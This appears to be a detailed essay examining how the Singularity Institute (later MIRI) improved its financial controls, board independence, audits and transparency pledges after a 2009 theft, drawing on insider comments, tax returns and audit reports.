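Most of the improvements to the institute's management date from 2010 to 2012, and nearly everything known about them comes from insiders: Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and a few LessWrong commenters who had evidently worked at the institute or knew it well. MIRI's published auditor's reports begin with 2016, so there is no published audit to check these accounts against.

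### Willey's changes after the theft

In a May 2012 comment on Karnofsky's critique, Muehlhauser credited Willey with several improvements from before his time. He wrote that she had built a "real" board, started monthly board meetings in February 2010 and begun monthly financial reports that December. She also started tracking the Summit's costs, looked for sponsors, and played a large part in canceling programs that returned little for the money.

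Muehlhauser put "real" in quotation marks, which suggests that the earlier board had existed mostly on paper. If so, that helps explain why nobody noticed that spending was thousands of dollars a month higher than it should have been. Muehlhauser arrived more than a year after the first of these meetings and must have learned about them from colleagues or records. But he was arguing that improvement had sped up under his management, so he had little reason to exaggerate what Willey had done before him.

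The board met monthly for ten months before it began receiving monthly financial reports. This order is odd, because a charity that had just lost so much money would normally want the reports first. The reports may have been delayed because Willey became chief operating officer only in April 2010 and also produced that year's Summit.

The reports probably showed totals for the whole institute. Muehlhauser wrote that before September 2011 almost nobody tracked the costs of individual projects in detail, and the only exception he knew of was Willey's work on the 2011 Summit. Totals would have been enough to expose the 2009 theft, which came to more than a fifth of normal spending, but a loss of a few hundred dollars a month could easily have gone unnoticed.

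### A board of donors

A commenter under *SIAI An Examination*, apparently an insider, wrote in 2011 that most of the board had changed and that it now consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major recent donors. According to the commenter, the directors could check the bank accounts online at any time and reviewed the transactions at their monthly meetings. The commenter added that the institute had pressed criminal charges rather than suing because it wanted people inside the organization to know that it would prosecute thieves.

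The commenter did not name the three donors. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser cited Tomer Kagan, a donor who was on the board by July 2012, as an example of the valuable people the Summit had brought in.

Under the IRS's draft *2008 Form 990 Core (Parts VI) Instructions* (2008), a major donor can count as an independent director on the tax form. The size of the gift makes no difference, according to Nonprofit Accounting Basics, a reference site. Directors lose that status if the charity pays them more than $10,000, apart from reasonable fees for serving on the board, according to an accounting firm's guide, *On Form 990, Part VI*. Vassar and Yudkowsky, who earned about $60,000 and $80,000, were therefore not independent. The three donors were independent unless they or their relatives had significant business with the institute. The IRS (2011) told filers that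 a charity may not use a looser definition of its own on the form.

The IRS cares about board independence mainly because of self-dealing. *Tax-Exempt Organizations and the Independent Governing Board*, by a law firm, explains that an independent board is less likely to give improper benefits to the people who control a charity. The new board was good by that standard, since the donors could outvote the two paid directors. The donors also had a personal reason to read the bank statements, because a thief would be taking money they had given.

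Directors who were also large donors could protect the accounts, but they were less well placed to judge whether the institute was achieving anything. Someone who has recently given a large sum has already decided that the work is worth funding and may find it awkward to conclude otherwise. Staff may also hesitate to argue with a director whose next donation will cover their salaries. A board like this did little to answer Karnofsky's worry that the institute listened mainly to people who already agreed with it.

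In *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan*, Muehlhauser (2012) said that the institute had for the time being dropped its goal of having five independent directors, because a smaller board was more efficient and he had heard too many "nightmare stories" about large ones. If Vassar and Yudkowsky had kept their seats, five independent directors would have meant a board of seven, which is a manageable size. An executive director also has an interest in a board that is easy to deal with. But three independent directors who read the bank statements every month protect a charity better than five who don't, so it matters more whether the monthly reviews continued, and Muehlhauser did not mention them in 2012.

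### From intern to executive director

Muehlhauser was living in Los Angeles when he first thought of joining the institute. He assumed he was not special enough to apply even as an unpaid visiting fellow, but Louie Helm talked him into it over Skype. In the video he recorded after his appointment, Muehlhauser said he had gone from intern to researcher to executive director within nine months of first making contact. Vassar had decided several months earlier to give up his salary, so the institute needed someone to run it, and Muehlhauser was "the favorite choice for the job." He did not say who had chosen him or whether the institute had considered anyone from outside.

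A reader asked whether it would look bad to have a former intern in charge. Muehlhauser was not worried, and replied that nobody at the institute needed to "pay [their] dues" before taking on responsibility. He acknowledged one drawback, the loss of a researcher from the small research team.

He also had no management experience, as he admitted the following May. By his account, this mattered little, because he could solve almost every problem by reading what experts recommended, asking people who had solved it before, and doing what they said. When he phoned the advisors, most were pleased to hear from him and said that nobody at the institute had ever asked them for advice.

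### The list of May 2012

In the comment crediting Willey, Muehlhauser also compared the institute before September 2011 with the institute eight months later. Much of the comparison was about publications and websites. On money and management, he wrote that the institute used to have a broken donor database or none, that its staff kept no work logs and had very little supervision, and that it had ignored its accountant's recommendations, which he did not specify.

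By May 2012 the institute had a full donor database. Muehlhauser kept spreadsheets of what the major projects cost, and the board could see a summary. Staff members shared their work logs with him, and he shared his own with them and the board. The institute had merged its bank accounts, which three or four people now checked regularly, and it was working with its accountant on better bookkeeping. Muehlhauser said these changes showed the organization reaching a "basic" level of competence, not an impressive one.

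The list makes financial controls seem to have improved later than they did. Muehlhauser contrasted the new checks with a period of "so little monitoring of funds" that $118,000 could go missing. But the theft happened in 2009 (he put it in 2010), and directors were already watching the accounts in 2011, before he took over. He acknowledged elsewhere in the discussion that the institute had insisted on some monitoring after the theft. To help prevent another theft, he reduced the number of accounts and had more people look at them.

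Timelines notes that Muehlhauser later got the credit for turning MIRI around and making it more professional. That seems fair for management in general, but Willey deserves at least as much credit for keeping the money safe. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) thanked her for organizing the Summit instead.

### What the new controls could catch

Each change dealt with a different weakness, and none was sufficient on its own.

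| Change | Weakness it addressed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly board meetings, from February 2010 | Directors could go for months without discussing the accounts | They had no monthly financial reports until December |
| Monthly financial reports, from December 2010 | Overspending could build up unnoticed | Small thefts are hard to see in totals |
| Online access to the bank accounts for directors, by 2011 | A director had to rely on what the staff reported | A payment to a fake supplier can look normal |
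| Spreadsheets of project costs, by May 2012 | A false bill could hide among real conference costs | Someone still had to ask for the invoice |
| Donor database, by May 2012 | It was hard to compare gifts with bank deposits | It covers only money coming in |
| Work logs, by May 2012 | Managers did not know how staff spent their time | Staff wrote the logs themselves |
| Merged accounts with several regular checkers, by May 2012 | There were too many accounts to watch | The checks came after the money had left |

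The directors' access to the accounts was probably the most valuable of these. In 2011 someone who seemed to be an insider thought that only the president and the chief operating officer could still use the accounts fully, while others could only monitor them. Willey was also responsible for the monthly reports, so one of the two people who could spend the money also reported the spending to the board. That is a poor arrangement even if the person is honest, but it is much less dangerous if directors can check the reports against the bank's records.

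A reader of Muehlhauser's list noticed the gap in its last control and asked whether the institute should adopt a "two-man rule" for payments above $5,000 or $10,000. Such a rule can stop a theft before any money moves, but a thief can easily avoid it by keeping payments small. With a $5,000 limit, a thief could have taken the whole $118,803 in 24 payments, or two a month for a year. Someone who checked the accounts regularly would have had a good chance of noticing those payments, so the rule works best alongside the checks the institute already had.

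When Muehlhauser described the controls again that July, he did not mention a rule of this kind. He said that at least three staff members regularly checked the accounts, as did a treasurer who was neither on the staff nor on the board. An outside treasurer is a safeguard because a dishonest employee has less influence over someone who does not work in the office. Having several people check the same accounts protects less than it seems to, because each may assume that another has looked carefully. The usual solution is to require one of them to sign off on the accounts every month, and Muehlhauser did not say whether anyone did.

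The institute also still had no professional bookkeeper in July 2012, more than two and a half years after Willey found the theft. According to *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan*, it was interviewing candidates and needed a bookkeeper to clean up its internal processes before an outside accountant could audit it. Several people were watching the bank accounts, but the books for checking those accounts were not yet in good order.

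### Why simple fixes took so long

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser disagreed in public about why the institute had not made these improvements sooner. Muehlhauser argued that it had lacked rationality, not money. He said that the donor database, the work logs, the tracking of project expenses and having a few people watch the accounts had cost very little. Better bookkeeping and closer management had cost more, but less than other things the institute had paid for, such as Ben Goertzel's research and apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows.

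Yudkowsky answered by listing things that cost money: Willey, Muehlhauser, Helm, the Center for Applied Rationality and "trying things until something worked." Muehlhauser replied that many of the fixes did not require any of these people, and that a reasonably rational person does not just try things until something works. Yudkowsky then explained that he had known he could not run the institute himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either.

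The known costs mostly support Muehlhauser. Another insider recalled that the institute paid about $33,000 a year for a chief financial officer, an accountant it shared with two other nonprofits. That was nearly as much as the $36,000 that Anna Salamon earned as a full-time researcher, according to Karnofsky's interview notes. The insider said people had informally expected the accountant to notice something like the theft and tell someone. The institute was already paying for financial expertise, so it would have cost little more to put that expectation in writing and ask each month whether the accounts had been reconciled.

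The timing of Willey's appointment supports the same conclusion. The institute hired her in December 2009, just after the theft had taken a large part of its reserve. Her salary in early 2011 was about $50,000, so the stolen money would have covered it for more than two years.

Yudkowsky's narrower claim, that donations kept the institute going until it found a capable manager, still holds, because even cheap fixes need a paid person to carry them out. Funding was also less certain than it looked. Muehlhauser reported in July 2012 that one donor had failed to hand over a promised $46,000 despite repeated reminders. The institute needed some money to survive, but it could have had someone read its bank statements without raising more.

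A lack of the right book also seems unlikely to explain the institute's problems, since Yudkowsky had reportedly read *Nonprofit Kit For Dummies* in 2000. Muehlhauser's recommendation of the guide so impressed David Gerard, the commenter who had compared the institute with the Wikimedia Foundation and other young charities, that he wrote a blog post about it. In *You need to read Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*, Gerard (2012) said that failing charities tend to last for years, burning out good people and sometimes harming their own cause by appearing to have it covered. He thought every struggling charity he had known should have read the guide before it was founded, but concluded that the institute had lacked someone with Muehlhauser's drive.

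The insider who remembered the accountant described an organization with too much to do. Salamon had read beginners' guides to managing people and being productive while she managed the visiting fellows, but not guides to running a nonprofit. Vassar relied on his earlier business experience and was close to burnout. People who might have noticed a problem were too tired to learn how to solve it, and hoped somebody better suited would catch it. Several attempts at a strategy document had together taken perhaps 400 to 1,800 hours, and each time the people involved gave up because it was taking too long. Muehlhauser said he spent over a hundred hours, with help from the rest of the staff, on the plan that the board finally approved in 2011.

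Overload is a believable reason for the unfinished strategy documents, but a much weaker excuse for missing the theft. Reading the bank statements would have taken perhaps twelve hours a year, and even the lowest estimate of the time spent on abandoned drafts is more than thirty times that.

A further comment suggests why. The first insider had said that the visiting fellows program was partly meant to find replacements for the existing managers. Another insider doubted this, and recalled that the institute scored fellows on a point system. Fellows earned points for conference papers and for karma, which is LessWrong readers' votes on posts, but none for improving the organization or taking on management. The only chores that counted were cleaning the house and giving people rides. When this person first offered to help run the institute, someone told them they were "too competent" and should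 do something more useful, such as starting another business.

If that is accurate, the institute treated administration as a waste of talented people's time, which would explain why it took a decade to make cheap, well-known fixes. It would also explain why the improvements came from Willey and Muehlhauser, who made them once running the organization was their job. But this is one person's memory, and the first insider remembered everyone wishing a better manager would come along. The managers may well have wished for one while rewarding other kinds of work.

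All of these people had something at stake. Muehlhauser looked better if the institute had been in a terrible state when he arrived, and Yudkowsky and the first insider were defending themselves or their friends. Muehlhauser had not seen most of the history and said he was repeating what he had heard. But he was criticizing his own employer in public, at some risk to his job. When a reader was surprised that he was allowed to, he replied that nobody at the latest board meeting had reprimanded or even questioned him. He later added that a conversation with Yudkowsky had changed his mind about several decisions that had looked like avoidable mistakes, but he did not say which ones.

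## The 2011 strategic plan and its transparency pledges

The institute made most of its public promises about openness in the strategic plan it released on August 26, 2011. Muehlhauser and Helm led the work with help from other staff and volunteers, and Muehlhauser spent more than a hundred hours on it. Vassar, still president, signed the opening letter. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), a short notice on the institute's blog, called the release "part of an overall effort to increase transparency."

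### Twenty goals without deadlines

The plan has three strategies: do research on making advanced AI safe, gather people and money for that work, and improve the institute's own organization. Under these, the Singularity Institute listed twenty numbered goals, many with subgoals. The goals range from looking for researchers at mathematics and programming contests to keeping the donor database up to date.

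The plan also covers what the institute would do with more money, a question the staff had handled badly in the GiveWell interview six months earlier. If donations stayed level, the institute would redesign its website and invite four to eight more research associates, and Yudkowsky would finish his books on rationality and return to AI research. With another $500,000, it would hire two full-time researchers, run a two-week summer program for young people who did well in mathematics and computing contests, offer large prizes for solving problems, and take in professors on sabbatical. The plan does not list the cost of each item.

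Contributions did eventually grow by that much. In 2013 they were $665,208 higher than in 2011, according to ProPublica, but by then the institute had replaced the plan.

One goal of the plan was to give every employee a job description and "temporally defined goals," but the plan set no such dates for the institute itself. Muehlhauser later recalled hoping to finish most of the list by the end of 2012, and said that the staff had knowingly included more than they could afford to do. It is hard to show that such a plan has failed, so Karnofsky's complaint about missing metrics was fair for most of it. The complaint was less fair for the transparency promises, because anyone could check the website for a promised policy.

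### What readers made of it

The plan persuaded at least one donor to give again. In the LessWrong discussion *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011*, a donor who had given $500 in January wrote that they had not been considering another gift, especially after reading the "disappointing interviews with GiveWell," but that the steps on transparency and efficiency had changed their mind. They gave another $500.

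Other readers mostly discussed the research and outreach. One asked why the institute wanted to hand its rationality training to a new organization but keep the Summit, and warned that a suspicious reader would assume internal politics. The reply was that the Summit might be handed over too at some point, but the training came first. The institute sold the Summit sixteen months later.

The same reader doubted the plan for large prizes. The reader argued that mathematicians already answer hard questions online for free and that most of the effort goes into stating the problem precisely, so the institute should do that first. Someone working on the plan agreed that this was important and said it was under way. Another reader wanted the institute to answer its strongest critics in public, starting with Karnofsky. The reply was that the institute had a list of papers in preparation that would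 address many objections, but did not want to be sidetracked by every critic.

In a separate discussion, a reader asked for the minutes of board meetings. A commenter who seemed to know the institute well liked the idea of more openness but said the board would have to decide whether to release them. MIRI's transparency page does not include minutes today.

### The nine pledges

The nine promises about transparency come under the second goal of the third strategy, which was to follow the guidelines of Charity Navigator, a website that rates American charities. They overlap heavily with the governance questions on Form 990, where a charity must state how many of its directors are independent, whether it has policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowers and records, how it sets officers' pay, and whether an accountant has examined its books. According to the form, tax law does not require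 the policies. The institute must have faced these questions when it prepared its 2009 return, its first full return since the IRS redesigned the form.

Muehlhauser went through the pledges in his review of July 2012. The table sets his answers beside later filings and MIRI's website.

| Pledge | Status in July 2012 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish Form 990s | Met | By 2024 the website had every return from 2000 to 2022 |
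| Have five independent directors | Dropped for the time being | Four in 2014, three in 2022 and 2024 |
| Publish audited accounts | Not met; the books were not ready | Accountant's reviews for 2012 to 2015, audits from 2016 |
| Publish a conflict-of-interest policy | Met | In force in 2014; on the website in 2024 |
| Publish a whistleblower policy | Met | On the website in 2024 |
| Publish a records retention policy | In preparation | In force by 2014; on the website in 2024 |
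| Publish a policy on officers' pay | Met | The 2014 return describes the process; on the website in 2024 |
| Publish a privacy policy | Met | On the website in 2024 |
| List the board on the website | Met | Returns also name the directors |

The institute met six of its nine pledges within eleven months and a seventh by 2014. It met an eighth, the audit, for 2016, but never met the one on independent directors. Muehlhauser was reviewing his own work, but there is little reason to doubt his review here, since a false claim that a document was on the website would have been easy to expose.

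The six quick pledges were also the easiest. A charity can adapt a standard policy in an afternoon, and the law already required the institute to show its returns to anyone who asked. Posting the returns still saved donors from having to search outside databases, as Reinhart had done. Only the audit and the larger board would have brought in outsiders to question the managers. These two pledges were also the most relevant to the theft, but the institute postponed one and dropped the other.

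### What the policies are worth

MIRI's *Document Retention and Destruction Policy* is undated, but it was probably drafted before the organization changed its name in January 2013. In many places it calls the organization "Machine Intelligence Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence," evidently because someone took a text written for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and replaced only the first part of the name. This dating also fits Muehlhauser's remark that the policy was in the works in July 2012.

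The policy also looks adapted from a template, because it has rules for construction documents and for sales at a box office or gift shop. The useful rules are the financial ones, which require MIRI to keep its general ledgers permanently and its bank statements, reconciliations and invoices for seven years. MIRI could therefore have shredded its 2009 bank statements after 2016, although it must suspend all destruction while a lawsuit or official investigation is pending. The chief financial officer is responsible for deciding which records have expired and for destroying them. It would be safer to have someone else approve the list, since a dishonest finance officer would most want to destroy financial records.

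The policy on pay addresses one of Reinhart's complaints, that the returns did not describe how the institute decided on raises. In the 2014 return, as reproduced by Siviq, MIRI explained that the board approves officers' pay after looking at what similar organizations pay for similar work, excludes anyone with a conflict of interest from the decision, and records its reasons. The 2022 return repeats this explanation almost word for word. The repeated wording shows that MIRI has a policy, but it is weak evidence of how carefully the board applies it.

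Yudkowsky's large raise is a better test. His pay went from $188,233 in 2022 to $573,477 in 2023, according to ProPublica. MIRI had already paid another employee, Edward Kmett, $599,902 in 2021. If the board followed its policy, it compared Yudkowsky's new pay with salaries elsewhere, and he took no part in the vote. A donor would learn much more from that comparison than from the policy, but MIRI does not list it among the documents on its transparency page.

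### Five independent directors

MIRI came closest to meeting this pledge in 2014, when four of its five board members were independent, according to Siviq. Yudkowsky was the only director on the payroll. The other four were Edwin Evans (chair), Kevin Fischer (treasurer), Matthew Fallshaw and Michael Vassar. Vassar could count as independent because MIRI no longer paid him, but he had a stake in the institute's past decisions because he had run it when it discovered the theft.

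The board has become less independent since then. MIRI's return for 2024 shows that it still had five members, but only three were independent, presumably the unpaid members, Evans, Blake Borgeson and Anna Salamon. The other two were Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president. Yudkowsky had also replaced Evans as chair by 2023, so MIRI's highest-paid person now leads the board that supervises its managers, though the three unpaid directors can still outvote the two paid ones.

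Muehlhauser dropped the target to keep the board small, but MIRI could have met it in 2024 by replacing Yudkowsky and Soares with outsiders, without adding seats.

### Why there was no audit in 2012

In July 2012 Muehlhauser wanted to hire a bookkeeper before paying for an audit. This was sensible, because a charity with disorganized records ends up paying an expensive accountant to do a bookkeeper's job, and the auditor may decline to give an opinion.

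Cost was the other obstacle. The debate about the missing audit included an offer to earmark donations for one. Those donations could have paid the auditor but would not have put the books in order, so a gift toward a bookkeeper would have been more useful in 2012.

Contrary to another claim made in the debate, the IRS has no rule calling for an audit once a charity takes in more than $2 million a year. Charities report on Form 990 whether an accountant compiled, reviewed or audited their financial statements, and they may answer no. The form treats an audit as compulsory only for charities with large federal grants. ProPublica, which collects those audits, gives the threshold as $750,000 of federal money spent in a year. MIRI's returns for 2014 and 2022 both state that it did not need such an audit.

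The $2 million figure comes from California's Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004, so the claim attributed it to the wrong government. The act applies to charities with gross revenue of at least that much in a year, excluding certain government grants and contracts. They must have an independent accountant audit their financial statements, make the result public and appoint an audit committee. The institute was below the threshold in 2012 in either case, even with the money from selling its assets.

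### The first audited year

MIRI seems to have had its first audit when the law began to require one. Its revenue passed $2 million in 2016, and it lists its first auditor's report for the same year.

| Year | Revenue | Outside accountant's report |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | Review |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | Review |
| 2014 | $1,127,845 | Review |
| 2015 | $1,659,357 | Review |
| 2016 | $2,358,852 | Audit |
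| 2017 | $5,937,897 | Audit |

Another possible explanation is that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that made its first grant to MIRI in August 2016, asked for audited accounts. But the grant also helped take revenue over the limit, so MIRI would have needed the audit anyway.

The table makes 2014 look a little clearer than it is. MIRI reported gross receipts of $2,128,774 that year, which exceeded the limit because they include the full price of any investments sold. Its financial statements show revenue of $1,625,725, and MIRI evidently concluded that it did not need an audit.

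By then it could easily have paid for one. It had finished 2013 with $1.78 million in net assets, and in 2014 it spent $107,971 on lawyers but only $8,381 on accounting. The books must also have been in reasonable order, since an outside accountant had reviewed them two years running. The July 2012 explanation was a good reason to wait a year or so, but not until 2016.

The review for 2012 is the first published report by an outside accountant on the institute's books, and it covers the period when Muehlhauser was hiring a bookkeeper. No outsider is known to have examined the books for the year of the theft or the two years after it.

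MIRI has also continued to have audits when it probably did not have to. It published an auditor's report for 2022, when its revenue was $1,906,891 and even its gross receipts were under $2 million. Siviq's summary of the 2022 return could mislead donors, because it has "No" beside audited financial statements. That line appears to come from a different question on the form, about whether a charity was part of a group of organizations that had a joint audit.

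### Progress reports, questions and a review in public

Besides the nine pledges, the plan included talking to donors more often. The institute began publishing monthly progress reports, which had become a newsletter by July 2012. After he became executive director, Muehlhauser also invited questions on LessWrong and answered them on video.

The July 2012 review was more informative than either, because Muehlhauser went through the goals in the plan's order and so could not quietly leave out the failures. Some results were good. He reported that the institute had secured its lines of credit, moved much of its money into a higher-interest savings account, and published more peer-reviewed work in 2012 than in all earlier years combined. Volunteers were doing two to five times as much work each month as before.

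He also listed what had gone wrong. The institute had done little to estimate the risk from AI and had not tried for outside grants, because it still needed to be "fixed up" first. Yudkowsky's books were on hold. Nobody had written job descriptions, since roles at such a small organization changed too quickly. Overall, he thought the institute was a bit behind where he had hoped, mostly because launching the Center for Applied Rationality had taken so much effort. He warned that reform would stall unless fundraising improved within three to six months.

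Readers generally liked the review, though one was disappointed about the books and another asked for an analysis of what might go wrong in the coming year. One reader compared it with the Singularity Research Challenge of 2010, an earlier set of goals they had proposed to test whether the institute could make progress. The review also promised that Yudkowsky's series of posts on open problems in AI safety would start in late August. In late September, someone asked whether it was still coming.

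The institute does not seem to have published a second review of the plan. In April 2013, renamed MIRI, it published a strategy for that year that focused on mathematical research, and the announcement of the old plan is now marked obsolete. The new priorities made sense for an organization that had given up its conference and its training program. But the two unfinished pledges had no public deadline or progress report, so donors who wanted to know about the audit had to keep checking the website.

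MIRI did disclose one sum that may concern the theft, but in a place where few donors would look. A supplementary note in its 2014 return, which Siviq reproduces, lists $14,316 as "Recovered loss from settlement" without identifying the loss. Repayments under the stipulated judgments would fit that description. If so, MIRI recovered about 12% of the stolen $118,803 in that entry alone, more than the several thousand dollars that Muehlhauser reported in 2012.

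### The donor list

The plan promised an up-to-date list of donors, and MIRI still keeps one, naming people who have given $5,000 or more and want to be acknowledged. In November 2024, MIRI counted 4,488 separate donors since 2000. Reinhart had not been able to find a figure like this in 2011.

The list is less helpful for judging how much MIRI depends on a few people. MIRI's transparency page lists twelve contributors of at least $500,000, three of them anonymous investors in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The list seems to run from the largest total to the smallest. If so, one of those three is MIRI's biggest donor ever. Donors have every right to stay anonymous, but outsiders then can't tell whether they have any other connection with the organization.

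Tax returns provide a rough measure instead. A charity must show that it has broad enough public support, so it reports how much of its support over five years came from large gifts. In its 2024 return, MIRI reported $16.3 million in contributions from 2020 to 2024. Of this, $4.4 million came from the portion of individual donors' gifts above a limit of about $361,000 per donor.

That makes MIRI look less dependent on large donors than it was. MIRI received $25.8 million in contributions in 2021, but this calculation includes only $5.3 million for that year. The form's instructions require charities to leave out "unusual grants," which is presumably why MIRI left out about $20.5 million. The whole amount appears in the return for 2021, but someone who read only the newest return would miss the largest gifts of the period.

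### What MIRI publishes now

As of August 2026, MIRI's transparency page has four accountant's reviews and ten auditor's reports, along with its tax returns and policies. The policies go beyond the plan's pledges, with one on harassment and equal opportunity and another on the environment.

The auditors signed MIRI's latest audited *Financial Statements*, for 2025, on July 15, 2026. They gave an unqualified opinion, meaning that they found the statements fair in all material respects. MIRI took in $4.6 million in 2025 and spent $7.7 million, about half of it on outreach. It ended the year with net assets of $12.4 million, enough to cover about nineteen months of spending at that rate. In 2011, Reinhart had advised holding a year's spending in reserve.

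Donors now get audited figures well before the tax return. The auditors finished their report on 2024 in June 2025, and MIRI signed the return for that year in November. Anyone with both documents can also check one against the other, which Reinhart could not do. At first sight, their figures for 2024 differ.

| 2024 | Tax return | Audited statements |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,534,913 | $2,065,433 |
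| Expenses | $6,508,701 | $6,481,120 |
| Net assets, end of year | $15,242,215 | $15,242,215 |

The auditors counted a $558,101 rise in the value of investments MIRI still held, which the tax form records separately from revenue. They also subtracted about $27,580 in investment fees from income instead of listing them as an expense. These two differences explain the gap to within a dollar.

The cash flow statement in the audited report for 2025 has a harmless error in its heading, which gives the year as 2024 although the figures are for 2025.

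The auditors studied MIRI's internal controls to plan the audit, but gave no opinion on whether the controls are effective. They also warned that fraud is harder to detect than error, because it may involve forgery or collusion. A loss as large as the 2009 theft would be about 1.6% of MIRI's spending in 2025, small enough that an audit might not find it. Whoever reads the bank statements each month would still be the most likely to catch it, and none of the policies that MIRI lists covers who does that or who may approve a payment.
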